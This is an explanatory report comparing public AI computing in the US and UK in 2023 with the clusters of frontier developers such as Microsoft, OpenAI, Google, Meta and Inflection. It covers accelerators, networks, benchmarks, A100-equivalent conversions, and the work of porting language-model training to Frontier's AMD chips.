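# Public computing for AI in the US and UK compared with frontier developers' clusters in 2023

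## What does AI computing consist of, and how can two machines be compared?

In early 2023 a handful of companies trained the most capable AI models on clusters of specialised chips that they owned or rented. Governments and universities in the United States and the United Kingdom relied instead on supercomputers shared by scientists from many disciplines. The US Department of Energy owned the world's top-ranked supercomputer, Frontier, at Oak Ridge. Yet the UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023) found in March that British researchers could use fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, when Meta had used 21,400 of them the year before. ChatGPT's release a few months earlier made this difference matter to people who had never thought about supercomputers, because if only companies had the machines, others might be unable to examine the models. How far apart were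 public machines and the developers' clusters in 2023? And could any public machine have hosted a frontier model, meaning run a copy of it outside its developer's control, so that a government could test it? The answer to the second question depends on security, software, access rules and the developer's consent as well as the number of chips.

### Chips, memory and network

An accelerator is a chip built to do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, mostly multiplies large tables of numbers. Accelerators such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) do this much faster than an ordinary computer's general-purpose processor. Speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on non-integer numbers per second. A good smartphone reaches about a trillion (10^12) FLOP/s.

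Summit, Frontier's predecessor at Oak Ridge, illustrates how much of a modern supercomputer's speed comes from accelerators. WikiChip Fuse's *ORNL's 200-petaFLOPS Summit Supercomputer Has Arrived, To Become World's Fastest* puts the combined peak of its 9,216 general-purpose processors at about 10 petaflop/s (10^15 operations per second each) and the combined peak of its 27,648 Nvidia V100 GPUs at about 216 petaflop/s.

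A chip can't calculate with numbers it hasn't yet received, so its performance depends partly on how much memory it has and how fast it can read it. The A100, the standard AI chip at the start of 2023, had 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory and could read up to about 2,000 gigabytes per second, according to Nvidia's data sheet (2021). Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* that the largest language models do not fit even into a server with several GPUs. Developers therefore spread one model over many chips, which have to exchange results constantly.

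Data move more slowly with each step away from the chip. *Summit Architecture Overview* (Papatheodore, 2019) reports that a V100 GPU in Summit reads its own memory at 900 gigabytes per second, while its link to a neighbouring chip in the same server runs at 50 gigabytes per second. The six GPUs in a server share a network connection of 25 gigabytes per second to the rest of the machine, or about 4 each if they all use it at once.

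There are several ways to divide the work of training, and they load the network differently:

- In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and works on its own batch of text. After every step, all of them must pool the corrections they have calculated.
- In pipeline parallelism, successive layers of the model sit on different chips, which pass their results down the line.
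- In tensor parallelism, several chips share a single multiplication and have to combine their partial results many times within one step. Engineers usually keep this inside a server, where the links are fastest.

Narayanan and colleagues found that naive use of the last two methods caused problems at thousands of GPUs. By combining all three, they ran training steps for a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 3,072 GPUs at 502 petaflop/s, 52% of the chips' theoretical maximum.

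A thousand chips scattered across a hundred university departments have the same theoretical speed as a thousand in one hall. The scattered chips can run many small jobs, which is what much of science needs, but they cannot train one large model in any useful time because they would spend most of it waiting for data from each other. The network makes a difference even with only two servers. In an experiment from *Large Scale Language Modeling* (2018), a training step on 16 GPUs in two servers took 0.91 seconds over InfiniBand, a fast network common in supercomputers, and 1.09 seconds without it. With InfiniBand, 128 GPUs worked 109 times as fast as one. This was an easy case because the model was small enough for every GPU to hold a copy.

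The UK government's review describes a quantum chemistry project by Imperial College London and DeepMind that needed 850,000 GPU-hours. No public machine in the UK was big enough, and commercial cloud services cost too much and lacked a suitable fast connection between accelerators. The team instead used JUWELS Booster, a German supercomputer.

A poor network can be fixed if the chips are already in one place. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that replacing the network usually costs about 10–20% of the price of the whole system. They treat the accelerators on one campus as one machine, though they note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have trained large models across several campuses.

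### What training, fine-tuning and inference ask of a machine

Training starts with a model whose weights are random. The chips process a batch of text, measure the error in the model's predictions and adjust all its weights slightly. They repeat these steps for weeks or months. This takes a great deal of arithmetic on thousands of chips at once, so both the chips' FLOP/s and the network connecting them matter.

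Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an existing model with far less data. This takes much less arithmetic, but the memory needed does not fall in proportion. If all the weights are to change, the chips must hold both the weights and the pending corrections to them. Fine-tuning a large model can therefore require several well-connected servers, even if only for hours or days.

Inference, the running of a finished model, doesn't change the weights. A language model produces its answer one small piece at a time, and the chips have to read the weights from memory again for each piece, so reading speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Nvidia's H20, which has about a seventh of the raw computing power of the H100 (the A100's successor) but matches it on some inference work. They recommend FLOP/s as the measure for training and bytes per second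 for inference.

People who test models need inference and sometimes fine-tuning, and they serve a few dozen colleagues, while a developer serves millions of customers. A machine far too small to train a model may therefore be large enough to run it for testing, provided the weights fit in its memory.

### Why the Top500 is a poor guide

Most public comparisons of supercomputers in 2023 used the Top500, a list published twice a year since 1993. The UK review used it to rank the country's machines. The list orders systems by their performance on one benchmark, Linpack, in which the computer solves a very large set of linear equations. The list's compilers acknowledge that people have criticised the choice of Linpack from the beginning.

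One problem with using the TOP500 to compare machines for AI is that it tests arithmetic at a higher precision than AI training mostly uses. A computer can store a number with more or fewer digits. Simulations of the climate or of a nuclear explosion typically use 64 bits per number, because small rounding errors can grow. Neural networks tolerate rounding well, and in the late 2010s developers moved most of the work of training from 32 to 16 bits, which saves memory and lets the chip do more operations per second. The TOP500 rules require full 64-bit arithmetic and expressly exclude solving the equations roughly at low precision and then refining the answer.

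That rule makes a large difference to the score. Summit achieved 148.6 petaflop/s on the standard benchmark and 445 on a mixed-precision version of it, as Nvidia's *World's Fastest Supercomputer Triples Its Performance Record* reports. Machines with similar scores on the list can also differ widely in AI performance. Pilz and colleagues compare Microsoft's Eagle with Japan's Fugaku, which has no GPUs. Eagle's Linpack score is 5.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s against Fugaku's 4.4 × 10^17, but its 8-bit performance is almost seven times as high, at 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s against 4.3 × 10^18. The UK review's statement that ARCHER2, Britain's most powerful public system, was 56 times less powerful than Frontier likewise understates the gap in AI work, because it compares 64-bit scores and ARCHER2's servers contain only general-purpose processors.

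The list is also incomplete. Owners choose whether to submit their machines, and cloud companies have little reason to. A benchmark run takes computer time and engineers away from paying work, and competitors can learn something about a company's plans from a published score. Chinese owners stopped submitting in 2022. Government laboratories are usually glad to appear, so the top of the ranking covers public machines far better than private ones. Frontier's first place in 2023 meant that nobody had submitted a better Linpack result, but companies could still have owned several larger AI clusters.

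### The 16-bit peak and the A100-equivalent

A fairer comparison starts from each machine's 16-bit peak, which is the number of accelerators times the maximum FLOP/s of each in 16-bit arithmetic. Anyone who knows the type and number of chips can calculate it, even if the owner has not run a benchmark. Using 8-bit peaks would overstate some machines' useful capacity for training, because few developers trained with 8-bit arithmetic in the early 2020s.

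Data sheets often give two 16-bit figures. For the A100 they are 312 trillion FLOP/s and, "with sparsity", 624 trillion. The higher figure applies only if the chip can skip suitable numbers in the model because they are zero, so the lower figure is the one to use when comparing machines. Advertised totals do not always use it. The UK review credits the Italian supercomputer Leonardo with about 14,000 A100s and 10 exaflop/s of "AI performance" (1 exaflop/s is 10^18 operations per second). At 312 trillion FLOP/s each, those chips provide only 4.4 exaflop/s, so the advertised total probably assumes sparsity.

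Dividing a machine's 16-bit peak by that of one A100 gives its size in A100-equivalents. For Summit, the sum runs as follows:

- 27,648 V100s × 125 trillion FLOP/s = about 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s
- 3.5 × 10^18 ÷ 312 trillion = about 11,000 A100-equivalents

The 125 trillion figure comes from Nvidia's V100 data sheet (2019). Oak Ridge gives a slightly lower total for Summit, 3.3 × 10^18, because it uses the 120 trillion per chip in Nvidia's earlier data sheet. The 4% difference is too small to affect any comparison here. Pilz and colleagues give Summit 3.5 × 10^19 in a footnote, which is ten times too high. This must be a misprint, since they also write that xAI's Colossus, at 2.0 × 10^20, has over 50 times Summit's performance.

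By convention, an exascale machine is one that can perform at least 10^18 operations per second (1,000 petaflop/s) in 64-bit arithmetic. Summit's 64-bit peak is 200 petaflop/s, so it does not count as exascale, even though its 16-bit peak is well above 10^18 operations per second.

Summit's 11,000 A100-equivalents are not the same as 11,000 actual A100s. Summit needs two and a half V100s for each equivalent, which means more traffic over the network. Each V100 has 16 gigabytes of memory, so Summit's total is about the same as that of 11,000 A100s with 40 gigabytes each, and half that of 11,000 with 80 gigabytes each. Software also makes a difference. Pilz and colleagues cite SemiAnalysis's assessment that AMD's MI300X was less useful than the H100 for large-scale training, although its theoretical speed was higher. A100-equivalents are good enough to tell a machine of 1,000 from one of 10,000,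 but not to determine which of two machines is better when one has 20% more.

### Peak, usable share and time allowed

No real job reaches a machine's peak speed. The share it reaches, called utilisation, depends as much on the program as on the machine. Narayanan and colleagues got 52% after careful engineering, and Pilz and colleagues assume an average of 40% for large training runs. Early tests on Summit with genetic data reached 1.88 × 10^18 operations per second, somewhat over half of its 16-bit peak. In 64-bit work, Summit reached 144 petaflop/s on Linpack, 72% of its peak, but only 2.9 petaflop/s, less than 2% of its peak, on HPCG, a benchmark that depends on moving data quickly.

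Managers of public facilities use "utilisation" differently, to mean the share of the machine that is busy. The UK review reports 88% utilisation for ARCHER2 and explains that anything over 80% is close to full in practice. A supercomputer can be full all year even if its jobs run at a small fraction of its peak speed.

The amount of computing a user gets also depends on their time on the machine. Public facilities divide this time among projects, and few projects receive the whole machine for long, whereas a company that owns its cluster can use all of it for one model for three months. A team with 5% of Summit's time for a year and 40% utilisation could perform about 2 × 10^24 operations, one-fiftieth of what the whole machine would perform in a year at peak speed. The quantum chemists' 850,000 GPU-hours, a large grant by British standards, equal 97 GPUs running continuously for a year.

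### What "government-accessible" can mean

A government may own a machine outright. The Met Office and AWE, which builds Britain's nuclear warheads, run their own systems and give outsiders little or no access.

More often, the state pays for a machine and others decide who uses it. UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, provides ARCHER2 for about 4,000 users, and panels award time according to research grants and special calls. A ministry that wanted to use the machine for a month would presumably have had to apply like other users or get the rules changed. The term "public compute" covers both kinds of machine, as well as systems that universities pay for themselves.

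Government staff can also apply to use machines, including some that belong to other countries. British researchers could apply for time on Frontier through INCITE, a programme for the US Department of Energy's computers. A government can also reserve a share of a machine's time in advance. According to a summary by the trade body techUK, the UK's later compute roadmap includes an allocation for the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models.

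Lastly, a government can rent computing power. Analysts at Britain's environment department trained models to find drainage ditches in peatland on a platform that uses Microsoft's Azure cloud. In principle, renting gives access to much larger clusters than any public body owned in 2023. Pilz and colleagues warn that renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, can be too expensive for academics, though a national treasury could afford it. A bigger problem for testing is that the cloud provider may have an interest in the result. Azure, for example, also hosted the 10,000 GPUs that OpenAI used in 2020.

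## How much computing did the leading AI developers have in 2023?

Microsoft built the machine with those 10,000 GPUs for OpenAI, and by the end of 2023 it had not published the full size of any successor. Most companies disclosed similarly little. Pilz and colleagues note that a company may announce its largest cluster to attract investors but has little reason to mention smaller ones. They searched for the machines used in the 25 largest known training runs and found a plausible candidate for about half, but official confirmation for only a third. The evidence for 2023 therefore ranges from published benchmark results to an interviewer's guess.

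### Microsoft and OpenAI

Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer who used to work at Microsoft, has collected the company's public statements about its AI machines. The first, the OpenAI system disclosed in 2020, had 10,000 V100 GPUs. OpenAI used it to train GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Microsoft said the machine ranked among the five most powerful publicly disclosed supercomputers, but never submitted a benchmark result to support the claim.

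Much less is known about the second machine. Microsoft executives said in May 2024 that they had delivered it in 2022 and that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on it. They gave no chip count, but Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, compared the GPT-3 machine in size to a shark, the GPT-4 machine to an orca and the one after that to a whale.

A Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral on 13 March 2023 describes how Microsoft linked "tens of thousands" of A100s for OpenAI and rearranged the servers on their racks to prevent power failures. Scott Guthrie, who ran Microsoft's cloud business, said the system probably cost more than several hundred million dollars. The report attributes ChatGPT to this system and doesn't mention GPT-4, which OpenAI released the next day. Both models very likely came from the same generation of hardware, though this is an inference.

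According to Data Center Dynamics, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 cited competition and safety as reasons for giving "no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute" or several other matters. Later that month Timothy Prickett Morgan, a technology journalist, asked Nidhi Chappell, who ran Azure's AI infrastructure, how many GPUs OpenAI's training used. She said only that the number was "a magnitude bigger than 256". He guessed that the largest job Microsoft could run would use 80,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but she declined to comment, so the figure is unconfirmed.

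The most commonly repeated estimate is that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 A100s for roughly three months. It comes from unconfirmed reports that the analysis firm SemiAnalysis published in July 2023. It fits Microsoft's "tens of thousands", and at 40% utilisation that many chips would perform about 2.5 × 10^25 operations in 95 days, a plausible amount for GPT-4. But 15,000 chips running for longer, or 40,000 for a shorter time, would fit the official statements equally well.

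Some physical evidence turned up in October 2026, when an American reseller, Core 4 Solutions, offered 300 racks of used A100 servers on eBay for $59.7 million. Mint's *IT hardware reseller lists GPUs from decommissioned Nvidia supercomputer on eBay* reports that the listing ended without a confirmed sale. Lockwood identified the servers as Microsoft's because the listing named a network card Azure had designed for its own use. Each server also had eight A100s, AMD processors and eight fast network cards, which matches the A100 system Microsoft described at launch, though other manufacturers sold similar servers.

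The number of chips is less certain. Lockwood gives 19,200 GPUs in 2,400 servers, but the listing text he reproduces describes 1,200 servers, or 9,600 GPUs. TechRadar's *eBay lists a $60 million AI supercomputer with 9,600 Nvidia A100 GPUs* also gives the lower number. Lockwood cites an article from the seller's parent company about a fleet of 21,000 GPUs, so the listing may have covered only part of what the seller held.

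Lockwood suggests that the servers may have come from Microsoft's "Iowa supercomputer", which the company described in September 2023 as one of the largest in the world. Pilz and colleagues think that OpenAI likely trained GPT-4 there. If both are right, the racks were part of the machine that trained GPT-4. However, Lockwood's link to Iowa is a guess based on the reseller's warehouse being in neighbouring Minnesota, and Microsoft ran A100 clusters for many customers. The sale is good evidence that Microsoft had thousands of A100s in identical racks, but it doesn't establish whether GPT-4 needed 25,000 of them.

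The evidence for Eagle is much better. Microsoft entered the system in the Top500 in November 2023, and it ranked third. According to the Top500 entry, its 14,400 H100s sat in 1,800 servers and reached 561 petaflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic, out of a theoretical maximum of 847. Such a score requires all the chips to work on one problem at once. Lockwood calculates that the run took 1,950 seconds (32.5 minutes).

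Eagle was also only part of a larger machine. Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, said in May 2024 that Eagle's 14,400 chips had been "just a fraction of the ultimate scale of that supercomputer", according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft deploying equivalent of five 561 petaflops supercomputers every month*. He said Microsoft was building the whole machine to train OpenAI's next models. He was describing its final size, and Microsoft was still bringing it online in November 2023, so his statement doesn't establish how much more of it was running then.

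Russinovich also claimed that Microsoft had since been adding the equivalent of five Eagles a month. Over six months, that would be 432,000 H100s across all of Azure. Pilz and colleagues estimate that Microsoft owned between 475,000 and 855,000 at the end of 2024. The claim is therefore possible, but it would mean that at least half of those H100s had arrived by May.

Microsoft also submitted a result to MLPerf, an industry test of AI training, in the same month as Eagle's benchmark result. Microsoft reports that 10,752 H100s completed the GPT-3 task in four minutes. The task starts from a saved copy of the model and covers only a short stretch of its training. At 40% utilisation, those chips would have needed most of a day to train GPT-3 in full. Nvidia entered a machine with the same number of H100s and finished about 2% faster. At least two companies could therefore run a single job on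 more than 10,000 H100s by the end of 2023. Microsoft may have used some of the same chips for MLPerf and Eagle, so adding the two totals could count those chips twice.

### Google

Google designs its own accelerators and does not sell them, so outsiders cannot use sales figures to estimate how many it has, as they do for companies that buy Nvidia chips. However, Google has explained in some detail how its machines work. Its main training chip in 2023 was the TPU v4, which had a 16-bit peak of 275 trillion FLOP/s, slightly below that of Nvidia's A100.

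Google assembles these chips in blocks of 64, arranged as a cube with four chips along each edge. Each chip has direct links to its six nearest neighbours. The links at the faces of a cube run through optical switches, which use small movable mirrors to direct light between fibres. A full pod has 64 cubes, or 4,096 chips, and a 16-bit peak of about 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The switches let operators connect the cubes differently for different jobs and replace a faulty cube with a working one without recabling. Microsoft connected its GPUs in a "fat tree", a branching network with enough capacity near the trunk for all the GPUs to communicate at full speed.

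The best-documented use of these pods is the training of PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters that Google presented in April 2022. Google reported in its paper on the model that training used 6,144 TPU v4 chips, split evenly between two pods. It used data parallelism between the pods, so the slower connection between them carried only the corrections pooled after each step. Utilisation was 46%. This is about as good as a company's statements about its hardware get, because Google gave the chip count and enough detail about the model for others to check that the numbers agree.

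A month later Google announced a cluster of eight such pods, or 32,768 chips, at its data centre in Oklahoma, with a combined peak of about 9 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Google offered the cluster to cloud customers as well as its own researchers.

Google published less after PaLM. When it released Gemini in December 2023, it said it had trained the largest version on TPU v4 chips in several data centres but didn't say how many chips it used. Pilz and colleagues found 72,000 TPU v4 chips in machines they could identify, and they think their list covers less than 4% of all the TPUs Google has made. They cite an estimate that Google produced two million TPUs in 2023 alone, but warn that public data are very limited. That total would include chips for running finished models as well as for training. Google may have had more AI computing than any other company in 2023, but nobody outside it could show this.

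### Meta

Of the large companies, Meta disclosed the most about its computing. In January 2022 it announced the Research SuperCluster, a machine for its own researchers that started with 6,080 A100s. Meta planned to have 16,000 by mid-2022 but didn't report reaching that number until May 2023.

The UK government's review attributes 21,400 A100s to Meta in 2022, more than the Research SuperCluster has even at its full size. The figure presumably includes other Meta clusters and, given the delay, may also include chips that the company had announced but not yet installed. It is a reasonable estimate of what Meta owned or had on order, but it does not show that Meta could use all 21,400 chips on one model.

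Meta used far fewer A100s to train a single model. The largest model in its LLaMA family of language models, released in February 2023, has 65 billion parameters and took about 21 days to train on 2,048 A100s, according to Meta's paper.

### Anthropic and Inflection

Neither of these start-ups ran large data centres of its own. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, named Google as its preferred cloud provider in February 2023. In September it made Amazon its main provider, as part of a deal in which Amazon would invest up to $4 billion. Neither announcement gave the number of chips Anthropic used. In April TechCrunch reported on a document for investors in which Anthropic proposed to train its next model on clusters with "tens of thousands of GPUs", but this plan is weak evidence of what Anthropic was running at the time. Pilz and colleagues could not match any of the three Claude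 models on their list of the 25 largest training runs to a known machine.

In June 2023 Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi, said that it was building a cluster of 22,000 H100s with Nvidia and CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs. An MLPerf benchmark result published that month came from 3,584 H100s in a CoreWeave cluster that Inflection had helped to develop. In November Inflection said that it had trained its new model, Inflection-2, on 5,000 H100s, less than a quarter of the planned number. More may have been installed by then, but journalists and policy papers that credited Inflection with 22,000 H100s in 2023 were citing the cluster's planned size.

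### The clusters on one scale

The table below converts these numbers into A100-equivalents, using 989 trillion FLOP/s as the H100's 16-bit peak.

| Developer and system | Chips | A100-equivalents | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft, GPT-3 machine | 10,000 V100 | 4,000 | 2020 | Company statement |
| OpenAI and Microsoft, GPT-4 machine | about 25,000 A100 | 25,000 | 2022 | Unconfirmed reports |
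| Microsoft, Eagle | 14,400 H100 | 46,000 | November 2023 | Benchmark entry |
| Google, chips used for PaLM | 6,144 TPU v4 | 5,400 | 2022 | Company paper |
| Google, Oklahoma cluster | 32,768 TPU v4 | 29,000 | 2022 | Company statement |
| Meta, Research SuperCluster | 16,000 A100 | 16,000 | May 2023 | Company statement |
| Inflection, chips used for Inflection-2 | 5,000 H100 | 16,000 | November 2023 | Company statement |
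| Inflection, full cluster | 22,000 H100 | 70,000 | Announced June 2023 | Plan |
| Anthropic | Undisclosed | Unknown | 2023 | None for running machines |

Most of the growth during 2023 came from the switch from A100 to H100 chips. Eagle had fewer accelerators than the reported GPT-4 machine but almost twice its theoretical speed, because the theoretical speed of an H100 is about 3.2 times that of an A100.

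A company's largest cluster is also much smaller than its total stock of chips. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that Nvidia shipped about 500,000 H100s in 2023 and that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's revenue that year. If Microsoft also received 19% of the H100s, it got about 95,000, six to seven times the number in Eagle. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle accounted for around half of Nvidia's revenue from its leading AI chips in 2023–2025. Much of this hardware ran finished models for customers. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft already had hundreds of thousands of GPUs for inference in March 2023, spread over more than 60 regions and too far apart to train one model together.

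### Months of use by one owner

Developers could train one model on thousands of chips for as long as they needed. Google trained PaLM on all 6,144 chips for 50 days, then on half of them for another two weeks. If the unconfirmed reports are right, OpenAI used 25,000 A100s for more than three months.

Large training runs are hard to fit around other users' work. Every chip has to finish its part of a step before the next step can begin, so one broken GPU can hold up all the others. Chappell's team had to write software that let a job survive such failures, and Microsoft was using Nvidia's chips in larger numbers than Nvidia had tested. A developer with sole use of a machine can restart a failed run immediately and keep the same engineers on it throughout.

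"Dedicated" computing may still be physically shared. Chappell said that OpenAI's work ran on the same Azure infrastructure that Microsoft offered to everyone. Microsoft also trained its own models on the resources it had built for OpenAI, and sold access to those resources to other customers. ServeTheHome's *Microsoft Azure Eagle is a Paradigm Shifting Cloud Supercomputer* (2023) said that perhaps the best thing about Eagle was that readers could use it.

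Few customers could have rented a cluster of Eagle's size. Chappell said in March 2023 that Azure's standard offer went up to 4,000 connected GPUs and that Microsoft would build larger clusters for customers who needed them. Lockwood thinks the usual size was 1,000 to 2,000 GPUs, because connecting 10,000 or more requires an extra layer of network switches that is worth paying for only if the customer trains very large models. Frontier developers got their clusters through agreements made well in advance, often with a cloud company that had also invested in them.

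### Ten times what a training run needed

Developers seldom needed all of their largest machine to train a single model. Pilz and colleagues compared the largest company-owned AI supercomputers with the largest training runs of 2019–2025. They calculated the theoretical speed each run required by dividing its number of operations by its training time, and then by 0.4 to allow for 40% utilisation. The largest machines consistently had about ten times that speed.

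PaLM was trained on just under a fifth as many chips as Google's Oklahoma cluster had, and LLaMA was trained on an eighth as many as Meta's finished Research SuperCluster had. OpenAI's 10,000 V100s could have trained GPT-3 in about a week at 40% utilisation.

The exact multiple is uncertain. Pilz and colleagues rated each machine by its highest speed across 32-, 16- and 8-bit arithmetic, and A100s and H100s are twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. For a model trained in 16-bit arithmetic on these chips, the multiple would be closer to five. The company with the largest machine in a given year also may not have done the largest training run.

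The remaining capacity was also in use. The calculation covers only the final training run, not the earlier experiments in which researchers train many smaller models to decide how to build the large one. Companies also trained several models at once and used some of the same chips to serve customers. GPT-4 may have been an exception. If OpenAI really used 25,000 A100s for three months, that run probably took up most of the machine Microsoft had built for the company.

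## What could the US Department of Energy's supercomputers do for AI?

The US Department of Energy runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons and do much of the country's research in physics, chemistry and energy. It has bought supercomputers for this work for decades, and by 2023 most of their speed came from the same kinds of chip that AI developers used. Frontier, the largest in service, had a peak 16-bit speed equal to that of about 46,000 Nvidia A100s, about the same as Microsoft's Eagle. But most AI software was written for Nvidia chips, which Frontier didn't have, and hundreds of projects shared the machine.

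### The machines

These were the department's main machines with accelerators in 2023:

| Machine | Laboratory | Accelerators | Main purpose | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | 37,632 AMD MI250X | Open science | April 2023 |
| Summit | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | 27,648 Nvidia V100 | Open science | 2019 |
| Sierra | Livermore, California | 17,280 Nvidia V100 | Classified weapons simulation | Installed 2018 |
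| Perlmutter | Berkeley, California | 7,168 Nvidia A100 | Open science | GPUs arrived 2021 |
| Polaris | Argonne, Illinois | 2,240 Nvidia A100 | Preparing software for Aurora | August 2022 |
| Aurora | Argonne, Illinois | 63,744 Intel GPU Max | Open science | January 2025 |

Frontier took first place in the Top500 in mid-2022. Oak Ridge accepted the machine in December 2022 but did not open it to all its user programmes until 5 April 2023 (Melesse Vergara, 2023, *Frontier Status and Updates*), three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4.

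The count of 37,632 GPUs comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Facts about Frontier*. Other documents give twice as many, because each MI250X card contains two processors that software treats as separate GPUs. Here, "card" means a whole MI250X and "half-card" means one of its two processors. Each card has 128 gigabytes of memory, more than any A100. According to the *Frontier User Guide* from OLCF, the Oak Ridge facility that runs the machine, every server has four cards and four network connections of 25 gigabytes per second each. In Summit, six GPUs share one such connection.

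The department stopped offering Summit in one of its allocation programmes from mid-2023, and Oak Ridge kept it running for a final year in 2024. Sierra used the same Nvidia chips, but it was reserved for weapons work, and civilian researchers could not apply to use it.

Perlmutter and Polaris used A100s, as most AI developers did at the time. NERSC, the department's computing centre at Berkeley, lists 1,536 Perlmutter servers with four 40-gigabyte A100s each and 256 with four 80-gigabyte ones. NERSC's annual report for 2023 mentions only the first group, so Perlmutter may have had 6,144 A100s in service that year rather than 7,168. Polaris was smaller, with 2,240 A100s, slightly more than the 2,048 on which Meta trained the largest LLaMA model. *Argonne Deploys Polaris Supercomputer for Science in Advance of Aurora* (Peckham, 2022) describes Polaris as a testbed for Aurora, which Argonne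 then expected within months.

Aurora was larger than Frontier by its specifications. It had 10,624 servers with six Intel GPUs each, according to slides from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF, 2023). Argonne finished installing the servers in June 2023, but Aurora's Top500 result that November used only about half of the machine and reached 585 petaflop/s, compared with Frontier's 1,194. Researchers could apply for time on Aurora in 2024, but Argonne didn't open it to the wider research community until January 2025.

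The department has since started to buy machines specifically for AI. In October 2025 it announced two Nvidia systems for Argonne. Equinox is due in the first half of 2026 with 10,000 Blackwell GPUs, which are two generations newer than the A100. Solstice is planned for later, with 100,000 Blackwell GPUs. The department also announced Lux, an AMD-based AI cluster for Oak Ridge, due in early 2026.

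### Moving AI software to AMD chips

By 2023, most of the software for training large models relied on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system for its GPUs. CUDA programs do not run on AMD chips, but AMD's own system, ROCm, includes a programming language called HIP that closely resembles CUDA. A tool called hipify automatically translates much of the CUDA code into HIP, and OLCF tells programmers who know CUDA that they have almost nothing new to learn.

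The best account of what the move involved for language models comes from a team made up mostly of Oak Ridge staff. Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, adapted Megatron-DeepSpeed, a widely used training program that combines code from Nvidia and Microsoft. Hipify translated the CUDA code, but several other problems remained:

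- The program normally compiles some of its components when a training job starts. This failed on AMD's system, so the team compiled them in advance and switched the feature off.
- The program's start-up code didn't work with Frontier's job scheduler until the team changed how the servers found each other.
- The program relied on an Nvidia library for 16-bit arithmetic, and the team had to work with AMD's developers to get a version for AMD chips.
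- The team also had to adapt FlashAttention, a faster method for one of the main calculations in a language model. This raised training speed by up to 30%.
- Communication between servers was more stable with an add-on that Amazon had written for its own cloud.

None of these problems was fundamental, but the team had help from AMD's developers and worked at the laboratory that ran the machine. Outsiders with a large allocation got a consultant from the laboratory, who usually looked after four or five projects. The software was also changing. Melesse Vergara lists three new versions of ROCm that Oak Ridge made available between July and September 2023, while an older one remained the default.

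FP16 and BF16 are two common 16-bit number formats, and BF16 can represent much smaller numbers. The MI250X rounds the very smallest FP16 numbers to zero, which can stop some models from learning, so OLCF recommends BF16. The Oak Ridge team ran its largest tests in FP16, which was good enough for measuring speed but might have caused trouble in a long training run.

More than a year later, training on Frontier could still be made much faster. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) describes tests on models of 10 and 20 billion parameters, using up to 192 cards. A Microsoft technique for reducing network traffic, which the researchers believed nobody had used on AMD GPUs, made training up to 40.5% faster than the basic method. Arranging the data to suit the different speeds of Frontier's internal links added another 70.7%.

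Summit, Perlmutter and Polaris had Nvidia chips, so they avoided the CUDA problem. Aurora's Intel GPUs needed yet another version of the software. According to ALCF, Polaris was partly for testing the programming methods that Aurora would use.

### A trillion parameters for ten steps

Dash and colleagues wanted to find out how fast Frontier could train language models of 22 billion, 175 billion (the size of GPT-3) and one trillion parameters. Memory was the first constraint, because training a trillion-parameter model takes at least 14 terabytes and each half of a Frontier GPU card holds 64 gigabytes.

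The team tried many ways of dividing the work, first by hand and then with a program that searched for good combinations. Many of the program's trials ran out of memory. For the trillion-parameter model, the team chose an arrangement in which each copy occupied 512 half-cards in 64 servers, with tensor parallelism inside each server and pipeline parallelism between them. Each server handled two of the model's 128 layers.

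The half-cards reached 38.4% of their 16-bit peak with the smallest of the three models, 36.1% with the middle one and 32.0% with the largest. These are respectable results for new software on a new machine, and not far below the 40% that Pilz and colleagues assume for large training runs. But they are well below what Narayanan and colleagues got from Nvidia chips two years earlier. On a model the size of the largest one, each A100 performed about 163 trillion operations per second, while a whole MI250X card performed 122 trillion, despite a 23% higher theoretical speed.

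The largest test used 3,072 half-cards, or 384 of Frontier's 9,408 servers. Each half-card worked as fast as in a test with a third as many, if the amount of text processed in each step grew with the number of half-cards. When the amount of text stayed fixed, efficiency fell to 87%.

The trillion-parameter model was trained for only ten steps because the team wanted only to measure speed. The team estimated that training such a model on 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations. At the measured speed, the 3,072 half-cards would need about 20 years to do this, and all of Frontier would need about ten months if it could keep up the same speed per chip.

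Frontier probably could not have used the whole machine to train one model with the same method. In the large test, six copies of the model each processed 1,600 samples of text per step, or about 20 million tokens in total. The team believed that the most anyone had used for an openly released model was 16 million. Frontier had room for 147 copies, which at 1,600 samples each would process about 480 million tokens per step. Very large batches can make training unstable, and the team named this as a major challenge in using much more of the machine.

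Smaller batches would leave many chips idle. The 64 servers that hold one copy work like an assembly line, because the last ones have nothing to do when a batch starts and the first ones have nothing to do when it ends. The paper gives the ratio of idle time to working time as (*p* − 1)/*m*, where *p* is the number of stages and *m* is the number of pieces into which the batch is divided. With 1,600 samples processed one at a time, this is 63/1,600, or about 4%. If 147 copies shared a batch of 8,000 samples, each would get about 54. The ratio would then be 63/54, so the chips would be idle for more than half the time. Other ways of dividing the model could have reduced the idle time, but nobody had shown this on Frontier by the end of 2023.

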